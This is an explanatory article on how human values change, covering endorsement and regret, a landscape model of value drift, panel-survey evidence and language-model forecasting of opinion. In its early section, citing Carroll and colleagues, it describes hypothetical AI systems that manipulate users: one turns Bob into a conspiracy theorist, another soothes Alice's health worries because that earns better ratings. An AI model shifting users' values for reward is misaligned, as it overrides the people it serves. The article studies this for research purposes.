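# Modelling how human values change and predicting which future values people would regret

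## What it means to endorse or regret a change of values

A person's *values* are the lasting standards by which they judge lives, actions and outcomes, as distinct from passing wants. Values change over a lifetime, occasionally because someone sets out to change them, but more often without anyone deciding to. Philosophers, psychologists and economists study these changes, and AI researchers now do too, because an assistant or a recommender system can change its users' values. The subject is hard because a person can judge the same change by the values they had before it or by the values they have after it, and the two judgements may disagree.

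Suppose Ruth eats meat and wishes she didn't want to. She thinks that people who care about animals for the animals' own sake are right, and she would like to be one of them. Five years later she eats no meat, but that alone doesn't show that her values changed in the way she wished.

A woman who stops eating meat has not necessarily changed her values. She may have learned that pigs suffer more on farms than she had supposed. If she always thought such suffering was bad, only a belief has changed. Or she may have moved in with a vegetarian who does the cooking, so her circumstances have changed. Or a film about a slaughterhouse may have put her off meat for a few days, which is a change of mood. Her values have changed only if she would now give an animal's life more weight than she used to, even with the same factual beliefs, circumstances and mood as before.

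All of these leave her with the same *preference* (a ranking of one option above another), and she picks the lentils over the lamb. A preference may change because values, beliefs or circumstances change, so people's choices are evidence of their values but not proof. *Value change* means any change in a person's values, whatever its cause and whether welcome or not.

Some theorists would object to this division. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a model in which preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or when nobody can specify or measure any change in belief. A critic can always attribute such a change to a new belief, such as Ruth's belief that animals matter, and philosophers still disagree about whether fundamental desires ever change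 in ways that a change in belief can't explain. A practical test is to see what happens when the belief is corrected. Suppose Ruth gave up meat because of a report on farming, and then learns that the report was false. If she starts eating meat again, her change depended on believing the report, but if she still avoids meat, it probably didn't.

The test will not classify every case. A man who moves to a rich city where many people sleep rough may find after three years that the sight no longer angers him. He may care less about poverty, or he may care as much as ever but have got used to the sight, in which case a year elsewhere would bring the anger back. He may not be able to tell which by introspection.

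Formal work often doesn't separate changes in values from changes in beliefs or emotions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an AI system acting on a person whose "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is by a given set of values. A *reward function* is the utility function that developers train an AI system to maximise, step by step. In the model, each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score −100 for a person today and +100 for the same person later. This generality is convenient, but a changed reward function in the model need not represent changed values in the sense used here.

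### Two judgements and four cases

*Prospective endorsement* means that a person would approve of a future change, judging by the values they hold before it. *Retrospective endorsement* means that they would approve of a past change, judging by the values they hold after it. Each kind can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

If Ruth really has come to care about animals, and is glad of it, the change is good by both her old values and her new ones. This is the easy case, and it is what people usually mean by growing as a person.

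Carroll and colleagues adapt the example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He does not pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will be averse to the life, so he would approve of it by his earlier values but not by his later ones. Beforehand, though, Derek approves only of the life, not of the aversion that comes with it. A clearer example of regretting a change of values would be a second meat-eater who, like Ruth, wants to have a vegan's values, acquires them, and then wishes he had his old ones back.

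In another example from the same paper, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he comes to believe it. Once he believes it, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he later stops believing. He would therefore reject the change by his earlier values and approve of it by his later ones. The paper also describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is content, an outcome her earlier self would have found horrifying.

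This third pattern can also arise without manipulation, as parenthood shows. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) considers people deciding whether to have or adopt a child. Someone may become a parent and come to value being one so highly that this outweighs the drawbacks of parenthood, although by their earlier values it did not. The reluctant parent makes the same pair of judgements as Bob. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that if one keeps the mathematics of their own example but changes the story, the influence can start to look desirable. The pair of judgements is therefore not enough to distinguish the good changes in this group from the bad ones.

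Finally, a person may disapprove of a change under both their old values and their new ones. After ten years on understaffed wards, a nurse no longer cares about her patients as she once did. She would have dreaded this at the start, and she now thinks her old standards were better, but she cannot get them back.

*Regret* is the judgement, usually felt as painful, that another choice would have been better. People can regret a change of values only if their later values disapprove of it, so Derek can regret his change but Bob the believer cannot. Regret also requires a choice. The nurse will have something to regret if she thinks she could have left the ward in time, but otherwise she may only be sad about the change. An observer can therefore learn little from the absence of regret, which is common to Ruth, who got what she had wished for, and Bob, who got what he had wanted to avoid.

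*Anticipated regret* is the regret that a person expects, before making a choice, to feel afterwards. Derek might expect it as he hands in his notice. People can overestimate or underestimate how much regret they will feel.

Retrospective endorsement can also be shallow. If Alice found out that her assistant had learned to calm her fears because calm users give better ratings, she might not mind, or she might be furious. *Reflective endorsement* is approval that survives when the person knows the relevant facts and has thought about how the value arose. Nobody knows whether Alice's contentment would meet this standard until she has the facts. The same doubt applies to an *adaptive preference*, which is formed by adjusting to what is available. A clerk whose firm passes him over for promotion every year may stop wanting promotion and sincerely say he is happier without it. A separate literature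 addresses whether such approval shows that a change was legitimate.

A *transformative experience* is one that a person cannot fully imagine beforehand and that changes their values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, which follows the philosopher L. A. Paul, it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences and life goals. An experience can do the first without the second. A first taste of durian, the example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches someone what durian is like and how they value it, but presumably doesn't change their life goals. Falling in love for the first time tends to do both, and Paul has argued that this combination is a problem for ordinary accounts of rational choice.

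### The shifting landscape

The shifting landscape of values, a model by the researcher Vojta Kovařík, can express the four cases compactly. It treats all possible value systems as points in a space where similar systems lie close together. Alice's values are one point, and those of the Catholic Church, a hunter-gatherer band or an AI are others. A function f(v, w) gives the worth of holding values w as judged by values v. Kovařík defines this score so that someone with values v, given a magic button that let them permanently adopt one of two value systems, would pick the one with the higher score.

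For a move from v to w, prospective endorsement then means that f(v, w) is greater than f(v, v): judged by the old values, the new ones are better to have than the old. Retrospective endorsement means that f(w, w) is greater than f(w, v). Fix v and draw f as a curve over all the w's, and the result is a landscape with hills and valleys. Move to a new v and the hills stand somewhere else. (The function itself never changes. It only looks as if the ground were moving because the person walks across it and each position comes with its own view.)

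People do wish for values other than their own, as Ruth did and the nurse does. They are counterexamples to an argument sometimes made that this whole enquiry is pointless, because every set of values is best by its own standards. On that argument, replacing A with B is by definition bad according to A and good according to B. In the notation, f(v, v) is greater than f(v, w) for every other w. Every change would then fall into Bob's group, rejected before and approved after, and nobody would ever regret a change of values or wish for one. The argument fails for people, though it may hold for an idealised agent with a single fixed goal.

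Three features of the landscape have names:

- A *stable point* is a value system from which every small change looks like a downgrade. Someone who arrives there has no wish to move on, at least not nearby.
- An *attractor* is a stable point to which values from a wider region are drawn. People who start out with different values in that region end up in the same place.
- *Value drift* is value change through many small steps, none of which seems important when it is taken. Kovařík's own picture of it is a person who is indifferent to each local change and whose values have nevertheless moved a long way by the end of a life. He adds that something similar could happen to a civilisation.

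Kovařík calls the model oversimplified and says it leaves out what value systems consist of and how a mind implements them. He counts everything an agent uses to make decisions as values, which is broader than the definition above, and his drawings show a space of many dimensions as a single line. More seriously, the model does not distinguish the abolition of slavery from brainwashing. It captures what they have in common, that people afterwards approve of what people before had rejected, but not how they differ. Nor is the possibility of drift in the model evidence that drift is happening to anyone, which would have to be established empirically.

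Because f contains only judgements about values, it leaves out the world those values lead people to create and the route from v to w. The approach of Carroll and colleagues has roughly the opposite gap. Their reward functions score events, and a person's wish to be influenced or left alone shows up only indirectly, when influencing them happens to earn the highest score. They suggest letting reward functions score transitions between reward functions, which would add roughly what f represents directly.

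### Drift by steps that everyone approves of

A person's values can drift even if they check each step, as a simple arithmetic example suggests. The example uses numbers chosen for convenience and doesn't describe anyone in particular.

Let values lie on a line, and let

f(v, w) = −(w − (v + 1))²

Under this f, whatever someone's values are, they think it would be best to be one unit further along the line. If the line measures concern for animals, this person is always in Ruth's position. At v, they score staying put at f(v, v) = −1 and moving one unit at f(v, v + 1) = 0, so they approve of the step beforehand. Afterwards, at v + 1, they score their new position at −1 and their old one at −4, so they also approve of the step in retrospect. The same holds for every step they take.

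Suppose they take five, from 0 to 5.

| Position judged | By the values at 0 | By the values one step before it | By the values at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | −36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −16 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | −9 |
| 4 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | −16 | 0 | −1 |

Judged by the values at 0, ending at position 5 scores −16, while staying at 0 scores −1. Position 2 is no better than staying, and position 3 is worse. Yet the person at 5 scores the start at −36 and would not want to return. The person approved of each of the five changes both before and after making it, but someone at 0 would reject the overall change and someone at 5 would approve of it. Repeating Ruth's case has therefore produced Bob's, although the person had nothing to regret at any point.

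Smaller steps make the process harder to notice. A move of a tenth of a unit raises the score only from −1 to −0.81, and fifty such moves reach the same place. A score shows only which of two value systems a person would choose, judging by one set of values. It does not measure how strongly they would choose it. Scores given by different selves are also not on a common scale, so it would be a mistake to add up columns in the table to decide which value system is best.

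The person at 0 goes wrong by approving each step without looking past it. The first step's score of 0 is the score for moving to 1 and staying there, but nobody at 1 wants to stay. If the person at 0 knew that the first step led to 5, they would compare −16 for ending up at 5 with −1 for staying at 0, and they would decline.

In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. He then accepts a million for a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to kill, which seems a good bargain because he can give the money to charity. On reflection, he might decide to take five such pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism, so he minds a further change a little less. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five per cent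 more murderous than himself, the series ends in a massacre. Gandhi tolerates these changes because he is paid for them, and does not want any of them for its own sake.

*Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) describes steps that each self wants to take, which is closer to the arithmetic above. Armstrong's target is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He imagines starting out with a wish to be more altruistic. His next self extends the concern to animals, and later selves extend it to all sentient creatures, all living things, everything worthwhile, and finally everything. The seventh Armstrong is distressed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and leave a world of undisturbed objects. Armstrong claims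 only that such drift is possible, and he wants his initial values to prevail when later ones conflict with them strongly.

One reader replied under Armstrong's essay that an eighteenth-century man might have refused the first step towards equal rights because he could see that it led to rights for women, and that his refusal would have rested on a false picture of the world. The reply is persuasive because values get no special authority from coming first, and the man's horror at women's rights may have been what needed correcting. But it works best when the early self was mistaken about facts, and correcting that mistake is a change of belief. In the arithmetic case, people are mistaken only about where the path leads.

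The problem mostly remains even if the path comes to an end. In a version of the illustration where people at v think it best to be at three quarters of v, someone who starts at 8 will want to be at 6, then at 4.5, and so on towards 0, which is a stable point and an attractor. By the values held at 8, staying there scores −4 and arriving at 0 scores −36. Kovařík notes that one could look for the stable point that seems best by one's current values, the one rated highest by its own values, or some compromise between the two. These are generally different points, and the model does not determine which to look for.

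Other changes come all at once. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* distinguishes big, self-transforming decisions from both conversion and drifting. The difference between decisions and drift matters for regret because a big decision happens at a particular time, when the person could have stopped to ask what they would think of it later, while drift mostly has no such moment.

A friend or machine helping with that question has to forecast the person's later values, forecast their later verdict on the change, and decide how much that verdict should count against the one they would give today. The two forecasts are separate tasks in practice. A questionnaire might record the same concern for animals in Ruth, who is glad she changed, and in the vegan who misses his old self. Oxford University Press describes the third task as a choice between present values, the values of possible future selves,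 and some compromise. Better forecasting will not settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues assumed throughout their analysis that the reward functions and the way they change were fully known, and still found no neat answer to which reward function an AI system should serve.

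## Measuring and forecasting how values change

Forecasting Ruth's values ten years ahead first requires knowing how much adults' values usually change. The best evidence comes from *panel studies*, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. Psychologists running these studies mostly use Shalom Schwartz's framework of ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In one of its questionnaires, people read short descriptions of others, such as a woman who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how much each person resembles them. Researchers then usually subtract a respondent's average score from their score for each value, because some people rate everything highly and the theory concerns which values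 a person ranks above others.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Conformity lies opposite self-direction, for example, because an employee given an order she objects to can't act on both. Bardi, Lee and colleagues found in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that the circle also describes how values change. In four studies of school pupils, British students and Australian adults, when a value became more important to a person, its neighbours tended to become slightly more important too, and its opposites less important.

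The scale is broad, though. The universalism items in the Australian study cover equality, peace, social justice, unity with nature, the environment and beauty, and none mentions animals. If Ruth came to care about pigs, her answers might hardly change.

### How stable adults' values are

The usual measure of stability is a rank-order correlation. It shows, for example, whether the people who cared most about security in one survey still care most about it in the next. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same rank, and 0 means the earlier ranking does not help predict the later one.

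*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The correlations averaged 0.69 between the first two surveys and 0.77 between the last two, so these people's values seem to have grown steadier with age. Bardi and colleagues surveyed 135 Australians twice over two years with a different questionnaire, and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.58. A larger and more representative study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), gave figures in between. It analysed seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020, and found that the correlation averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

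If the drop from 1 to 0.53 between the first two surveys were all lasting change, a similar drop would follow at each new survey, and after six such drops the correlation would be about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power). It was actually 0.44, so most of the reshuffling between neighbouring surveys must have been temporary, caused by moods, passing events or careless answers. We can roughly estimate how much lasting change there was by assuming that nobody's values really changed in the year between the first two surveys, and that noise alone lowered the correlation to 0.53. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 then gives a correlation of about 0.83 between people's underlying values at the start and at the end. Any real change in that first year would make the true figure lower.

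Values can change a great deal even when the correlation is high. If everyone in a town came to care more about security by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Averages are needed to detect such a shift. In Vecchione and colleagues' sample, achievement became less important on average, while power, the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) and the self-transcendence values (benevolence and universalism) became more important. In the Dutch study, the averages changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security and less about power and stimulation. The oldest generation's averages hardly changed.

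Longer studies find slow change well into adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used 18 years of data on highly educated German peace activists and 26 years on a representative German sample. In both groups, values changed until about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Conservation rose with age and self-enhancement (achievement and power) fell. But the representative survey did not use Schwartz's questions, and its conservation items asked how important it was to have a happy partnership and children. Answers to those would probably change between the ages of 20 and 40. Studies of this length are also rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most research following adults over time spans three years or less and relies on people who were easy to recruit.

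Age may matter less than what happens to people. Bardi and colleagues gave the Australians a list of 33 life-changing events, from the death of a spouse to a change of school, with points for how disruptive each event usually is. People with more points had changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25), while older people had changed theirs less, though this correlation was weaker (−0.15). The points did little to predict which values would change. They predicted how much the importance people gave tradition would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. So if Ruth were about to emigrate, a forecaster would have reason to widen the range of the forecast but wouldn't know which way to shift it.

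### Changed minds and changed populations

In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, start from this example and ask how such a change happens. Many people may have changed their minds, or older people may have kept their opinions until they died while younger people with different opinions took their place.

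*Generational replacement*, as this second process is known, can change a population's values substantially even if no individual's values change. Suppose a country has sixty equally large year-groups of adults, and 20 per cent of each group approve of something. Each year the oldest group dies and a new group of 18-year-olds joins, 70 per cent of whom approve. After thirty years the newcomers make up half the adults, and approval has risen from 20 to 45 per cent. A pollster who surveyed a new sample every year would see approval rise by almost one percentage point a year and might well report that people were becoming more tolerant.

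The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel attribute much of the change in modern societies' values to differences between generations. On their view, as Smallenbroek and colleagues summarise it, people acquire their values in their formative years and then largely keep them. As a society grows richer, its new generations care less about conservation and more about openness to change. A single survey can't test this, because seventy-year-olds who care about tradition may have become traditional with age or may have been so since they were twenty. Leijen and colleagues followed individuals over time and found evidence that generations differed from one another and that young adults' values changed as they got older.

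Kiley and Vaisey put the two explanations in the form of equations for one person's answers. In the *active updating* model,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

a person's answer is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since. The effect v becomes part of the baseline for next time. In the *settled dispositions* model,

y(t) = U + v(t)

the answer is a fixed personal tendency U plus a temporary influence, which has gone by the next survey.

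Three surveys are enough to tell these apart. Suppose a man rates his agreement that working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers, and he gives a 2 in the first survey and a 4 in the second. If he has updated his view, the best guess for the third survey is 4. If he has a settled disposition, his second answer is no more informative than his first, and the best guess is 3. Leaving out two scaling constants, Kiley and Vaisey's formula for the expected third answer is

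φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)

and they estimate φ from the data. A value near 1 indicates updating, and a value near 0.5 indicates settled dispositions.

They applied this to 183 questions from GSS panels of 2006 to 2014, and most of the change turned out to be short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on high-profile issues and in public behaviour such as churchgoing. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then checked the result with a different statistical method, treating each question in each panel as a separate case. Settled dispositions fitted best in 71 per cent of the 536 cases and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Settled dispositions fitted best in all three panels for 69 questions, and active updating for only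 three: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result suggests that the method can detect lasting change, because a gun that somebody buys stays in the house until they get rid of it.

A woman who has no opinion about government spending on parks and ticks a box at random each time still fits the model of a settled disposition, as long as her average answer stays the same. Neither method can show how many people changed, so a few converts like Ruth could easily go unnoticed.

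The GSS panels also last only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that findings of stability come from short panels, and that longer ones increasingly show change after major life transitions. The two sets of findings may be compatible. A value that drifted by 0.02 standard deviations a year (the standard deviation measures how widely people differ) would move by only 0.08 in four years, which is hard to detect, but by 0.5 in twenty-five. The short panels are therefore good evidence that sudden, lasting conversions are uncommon, but weak evidence against drift.

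### Real change and noise

When a question has only two possible answers, occasional mistakes can look like a lot of change. Suppose a person's view never changes, but each time they answer, there is a probability e that they give the wrong answer by mistake. Two answers will differ if exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). With an error rate of 5 per cent, 9.5 per cent of answers would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

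Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, faced this problem in a study of moral choices. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

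Depending on the comparison, an average of 6 to 20 per cent of people's answers differed from the answer they themselves gave most often. The formula above instead gives the share of pairs of answers that differ, which is higher. Someone with a slip rate of 5 per cent departs from their usual answer about 5 per cent of the time, but 9.5 per cent of their pairs differ. If slips are independent, 6 and 20 per cent correspond to roughly 11 and 32 per cent of pairs. A slip rate of about 6 per cent would therefore be enough to produce the instability seen in the easiest comparisons, without any change of values.

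The hardest comparisons had four facts in favour of each patient. People were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, which Keswani and colleagues take as a sign that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But a person can waver between two nearly equal options without any change of values, just as someone who likes tea and coffee equally may order tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday.

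The study also tested separately whether the way people decided had changed. For every person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each of the eight facts a weight. If a woman cared most about waiting time in one session and about dependent children a week later, her weights would differ. The researchers then used each person's models from different sessions to choose one patient from each of 10,000 random pairs, and measured how much more often the models agreed than they would by chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

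Weights of this kind are closer to values than single answers are, but they are still noisy. Slips among the sixty answers affect the model fitted to them, and people who answered inconsistently also tended to have models that shifted (a correlation of 0.65). The decline in similarity over time is better evidence of real change, since slips alone would not make sessions a week apart less alike than sessions a day apart. Even this decline has more than one possible explanation. Many participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't reveal which.

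For a forecaster the difference matters, because only real change will still be there next year. One way to separate it from noise is to ask the same thing twice in one sitting, as this study did. If nobody's values change within half an hour, disagreement within a session measures noise alone. Call that share d, and let c be the share of people whose real answer changes between sessions. The share of answers that differ between sessions is then

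d(1 − c) + (1 − d)c

Suppose that 9.5 per cent of answers differ within a session and 15 per cent differ between sessions. Solving for c, the share of people whose views changed, gives about 7 per cent, less than half of the apparent change. Researchers would need to ask those people a third time to find out whether they had changed for good.

### Methods of forecasting

The simplest forecast is that people will answer as they did before. Judging by the panel evidence, this is hard to beat for one adult over a few years, and the average of several earlier answers should usually predict better than the last one alone. Forecasts for whole populations must also account for changes in who belongs to them, which can shift a population's values even when no individual's values change.

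Trend extrapolation uses past survey percentages to predict the percentage in a future year, usually with a margin of error. The crudest version draws a straight line. Others give more weight to recent surveys (exponential smoothing) or estimate how each year's figure depends on those before it (a family of models known as ARIMA). None of these methods includes information about why opinion is changing. In the imaginary country above, a straight line through the first thirty years would correctly predict 70 per cent approval in year 60, but it would also predict 95 per cent in year 90. Approval would actually stop at 70 per cent once every adult belonged to the new generations. A forecaster who knew that generational replacement was causing the change would avoid this mistake, and could predict the next few decades from the opinions of today's young adults.

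In 2019, Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed a model that predicts the direction and relative speed of opinion change from ratings of which kinds of argument people connect with each side of an issue. Arguments about harm and fairness matter to nearly everyone, whereas arguments from loyalty, authority or purity matter mainly to conservatives. A position that rests on harm and fairness can therefore win over both liberals and conservatives, and the greater its advantage in such arguments, the faster it should spread.

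Made-up numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose 20 per cent of people support a position, and each year 6 per cent of its opponents meet an argument that converts them, while 2 per cent of its supporters become opponents. Next year's support will be 20 + 0.06 × 80 − 0.02 × 20 = 24.4 per cent. Support will keep rising, by less each year, towards 75 per cent, where equal numbers of people switch each way.

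Conversions on this scale are hard to reconcile with the GSS panels, in which lasting changes of mind were rare. Perhaps the arguments work mainly on people who are still forming their opinions. The arguments would then determine what each new generation believes, and overall opinion would shift as younger generations replaced older ones.

Language models can use written descriptions as well as percentages. In one self-published test on the GSS, which has run since 1972, they received survey results up to a cut-off year and predicted the later ones. They beat the trend methods by a factor of 2.2. But a model trained on text about the 1990s has an unfair advantage in forecasting that decade, so the fairer part of the test was the 2024 GSS, whose results came out after OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted that Americans would keep becoming more liberal, but their answers became less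 liberal in all kinds of groups, especially among Republicans and young adults. A forecast based on replacement would also have had trouble, since it depends on the young continuing in the same direction. A newer model might do better, but a fair test of it would need a newer survey.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tried to improve such forecasts by adding events. They used the World Values Survey, an international survey that takes place in waves several years apart, and divided respondents in China and the United States into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income. A group's answer to a question is whichever option its members chose most often. To forecast the next wave, the language model takes in

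- a description of the group and the year,
- the question and its possible answers,
- the group's answer in the previous wave, and
- an assessment of how three recent events may have affected the group.

It outputs a single answer. A program selects the events from a pool of several hundred per country (over a thousand for China) by comparing their descriptions with the kind of value the question measures, such as "security". A language model then assesses their likely influence. Pi and colleagues trained their models on the change between the fifth and sixth waves and tested them on the seventh, which took place in 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China. The scores below are out of 100, with partial credit for near misses on questions with a ten-point scale. "New questions" are those not in the fifth wave.

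| Language model and test | Group description only, untrained | Trained, with previous answer | Trained, with previous answer and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, China | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, China, new questions | 69.1 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| GLM4-9B, United States | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, United States | 52.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

The events helped a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the second and fourth. Which events were used also mattered. Without training, GLM4-9B scored 58.0 on the American questions with no events, 60.9 with three matched events and 43.9 with three random ones, so random events lowered the score more than matched events raised it.

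How much change the method can predict is less clear. Pi and colleagues did not compare it with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each group will repeat its previous answer. If most groups gave the same answer in both waves, that assumption might also score very well. Using only each group's most common answer also distorts the measurement of change, because a group that goes from 51 to 90 per cent support is recorded as unchanged, while one that goes from 51 to 49 per cent is recorded as completely reversed. Some people aged 18 to 44 in 2017 were also not in that age group in 2011, so a change in the group's answer may reflect a change in its members rather than people changing their minds.

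All the models date from years after the surveys they had to predict, which is the problem the 2024 test avoided. Better scores also don't show that the events caused anything, and Pi and colleagues say themselves that their method captures correlations. In one case study, the event with the strongest influence on Americans' economic values was the World Economic Forum, a yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders that most Americans probably don't follow.

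### The limits of simulated people

Larger language models may not solve the forecasting problem soon. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared three tasks: reproducing a group's survey answers, predicting what people do in psychological experiments, and forecasting how a respondent in a long-running American panel would answer in 2019, given that person's answers since 1986. Performance on all three improved with more computing power for training. Across 35 existing models, however, forecasting accuracy rose more slowly with model size than accuracy on most of the other tasks. Describing what a group thinks today and predicting what its members will think later therefore seem to be different skills. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so applying the trend to the biggest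 current systems is an extrapolation.

Another approach is to simulate a small society and track how its values change. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based about 1,200 simulated people on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a biography, a way of arguing and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Language models played these people in about 4,000 conversations on topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the program stored a summary, including any shift in the speaker's values, and gave it to the model the next time that person spoke.

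About half of the simulated people did not express their assigned values even in their first conversations. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted substantially afterwards, but this does not show that the simulations were realistic, because a character can start with the wrong values and keep them. Removing the demographic details made some of the models more faithful to the assigned values, which suggests that those models had been relying on stereotypes, for example about an elderly farmer from a certain country. By the end, simulated people with moderate values had tended to take on traditional, survival-oriented ones, and some combinations of values that are rare in the real survey had become common.

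Anyone using such a simulation to predict where a society is heading might therefore mistake the language model's own tendencies for a forecast. A check against the starting data would catch the first half of the problem. To rule out the second half, the simulated changes would have to match those in a real panel survey, which follows the same people over time. Matching the final averages would not be enough, because averages can shift in the same way whether people change their minds or are replaced by others with different values.

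### Predicted values and better values

Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* distinguishes predictive enquiry, which asks how values will change or are likely to change, from normative enquiry, which asks how they should. A correct forecast that most people in 2060 will approve of something answers only the predictive question. Someone with enough information could have forecast one society's turn to persecution as accurately as another's abolition of slavery. Likewise, the AI system that shows Bob conspiracy material might predict his later beliefs very well because it is going to produce them.

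The distinction matters in practice for a proposal behind the 2024 test of GPT-4o, that AI systems should aim partly at the values people are forecast to hold. A system following GPT-4o's forecast would have served values that Americans turned out not to adopt. A system with a perfect forecast would have followed the reversal instead, but neither forecast would show whether the reversal was an improvement.

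A defender of the proposal could argue that a forecast is some evidence about which values are better, because later values are often better informed. Danaher mentions American judges who have reasoned similarly, wanting their decisions to be on the right side of history. The argument has some force when people change their minds because they have learned something or heard good reasons, but less when one generation replaces another, because then perhaps nobody has held both sets of values and compared them. In either case, the evidence comes from how the values changed, which a forecast percentage for 2060 doesn't show.

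Danaher still thinks it is worth trying to predict how values will change. People who are convinced that present values are right can use predictions to guard against change, while those who doubt them can look for improvements early. He doesn't expect precise forecasts, and recommends mapping the range of values that a society might come to hold and preparing for several of them. However, publishing predictions may affect how values change. For example, a prediction that people will soon stop caring about privacy gives those who welcome the change an argument for relaxing privacy law now, and gives opponents a reason to organise against it.

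## Why people misjudge what they will later value

One way to forecast what Ruth will value in ten years is to ask her. Most adults' values change slowly, so even the answer "much the same as now" would often be nearly right. But psychologists who compare such predictions with people's memories, or with what the same people report later, find that people misjudge both how much their values will change and in which direction.

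### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. Nearly all took part through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important Schwartz's ten values were to them. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers measured the difference between each person's two sets of ratings, counting both rises and falls as change. They then compared 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories, 19-year-olds' with 29-year-olds', and so on, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. Across the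 age range, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the *end of history illusion*, because people seem to think they have only recently become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

The result was the same for personality and tastes. In the study of tastes, people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday had been different ten years ago or would be different in ten years.

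| What people described | Participants | Remembered change minus predicted change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2,717 | about 0.9 |
| Tastes | 7,130 | about 0.4 |
| Personality | 7,519 | about 0.3 |

The gaps in the table are approximate. Each is double its regression coefficient in the paper (0.46, 0.19 and 0.14) because the researchers coded the two groups as +1 and −1. For values, the gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

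In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform the following week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last. The difference might also arise because a band that was popular ten years ago is often past its best. The payments were also hypothetical.

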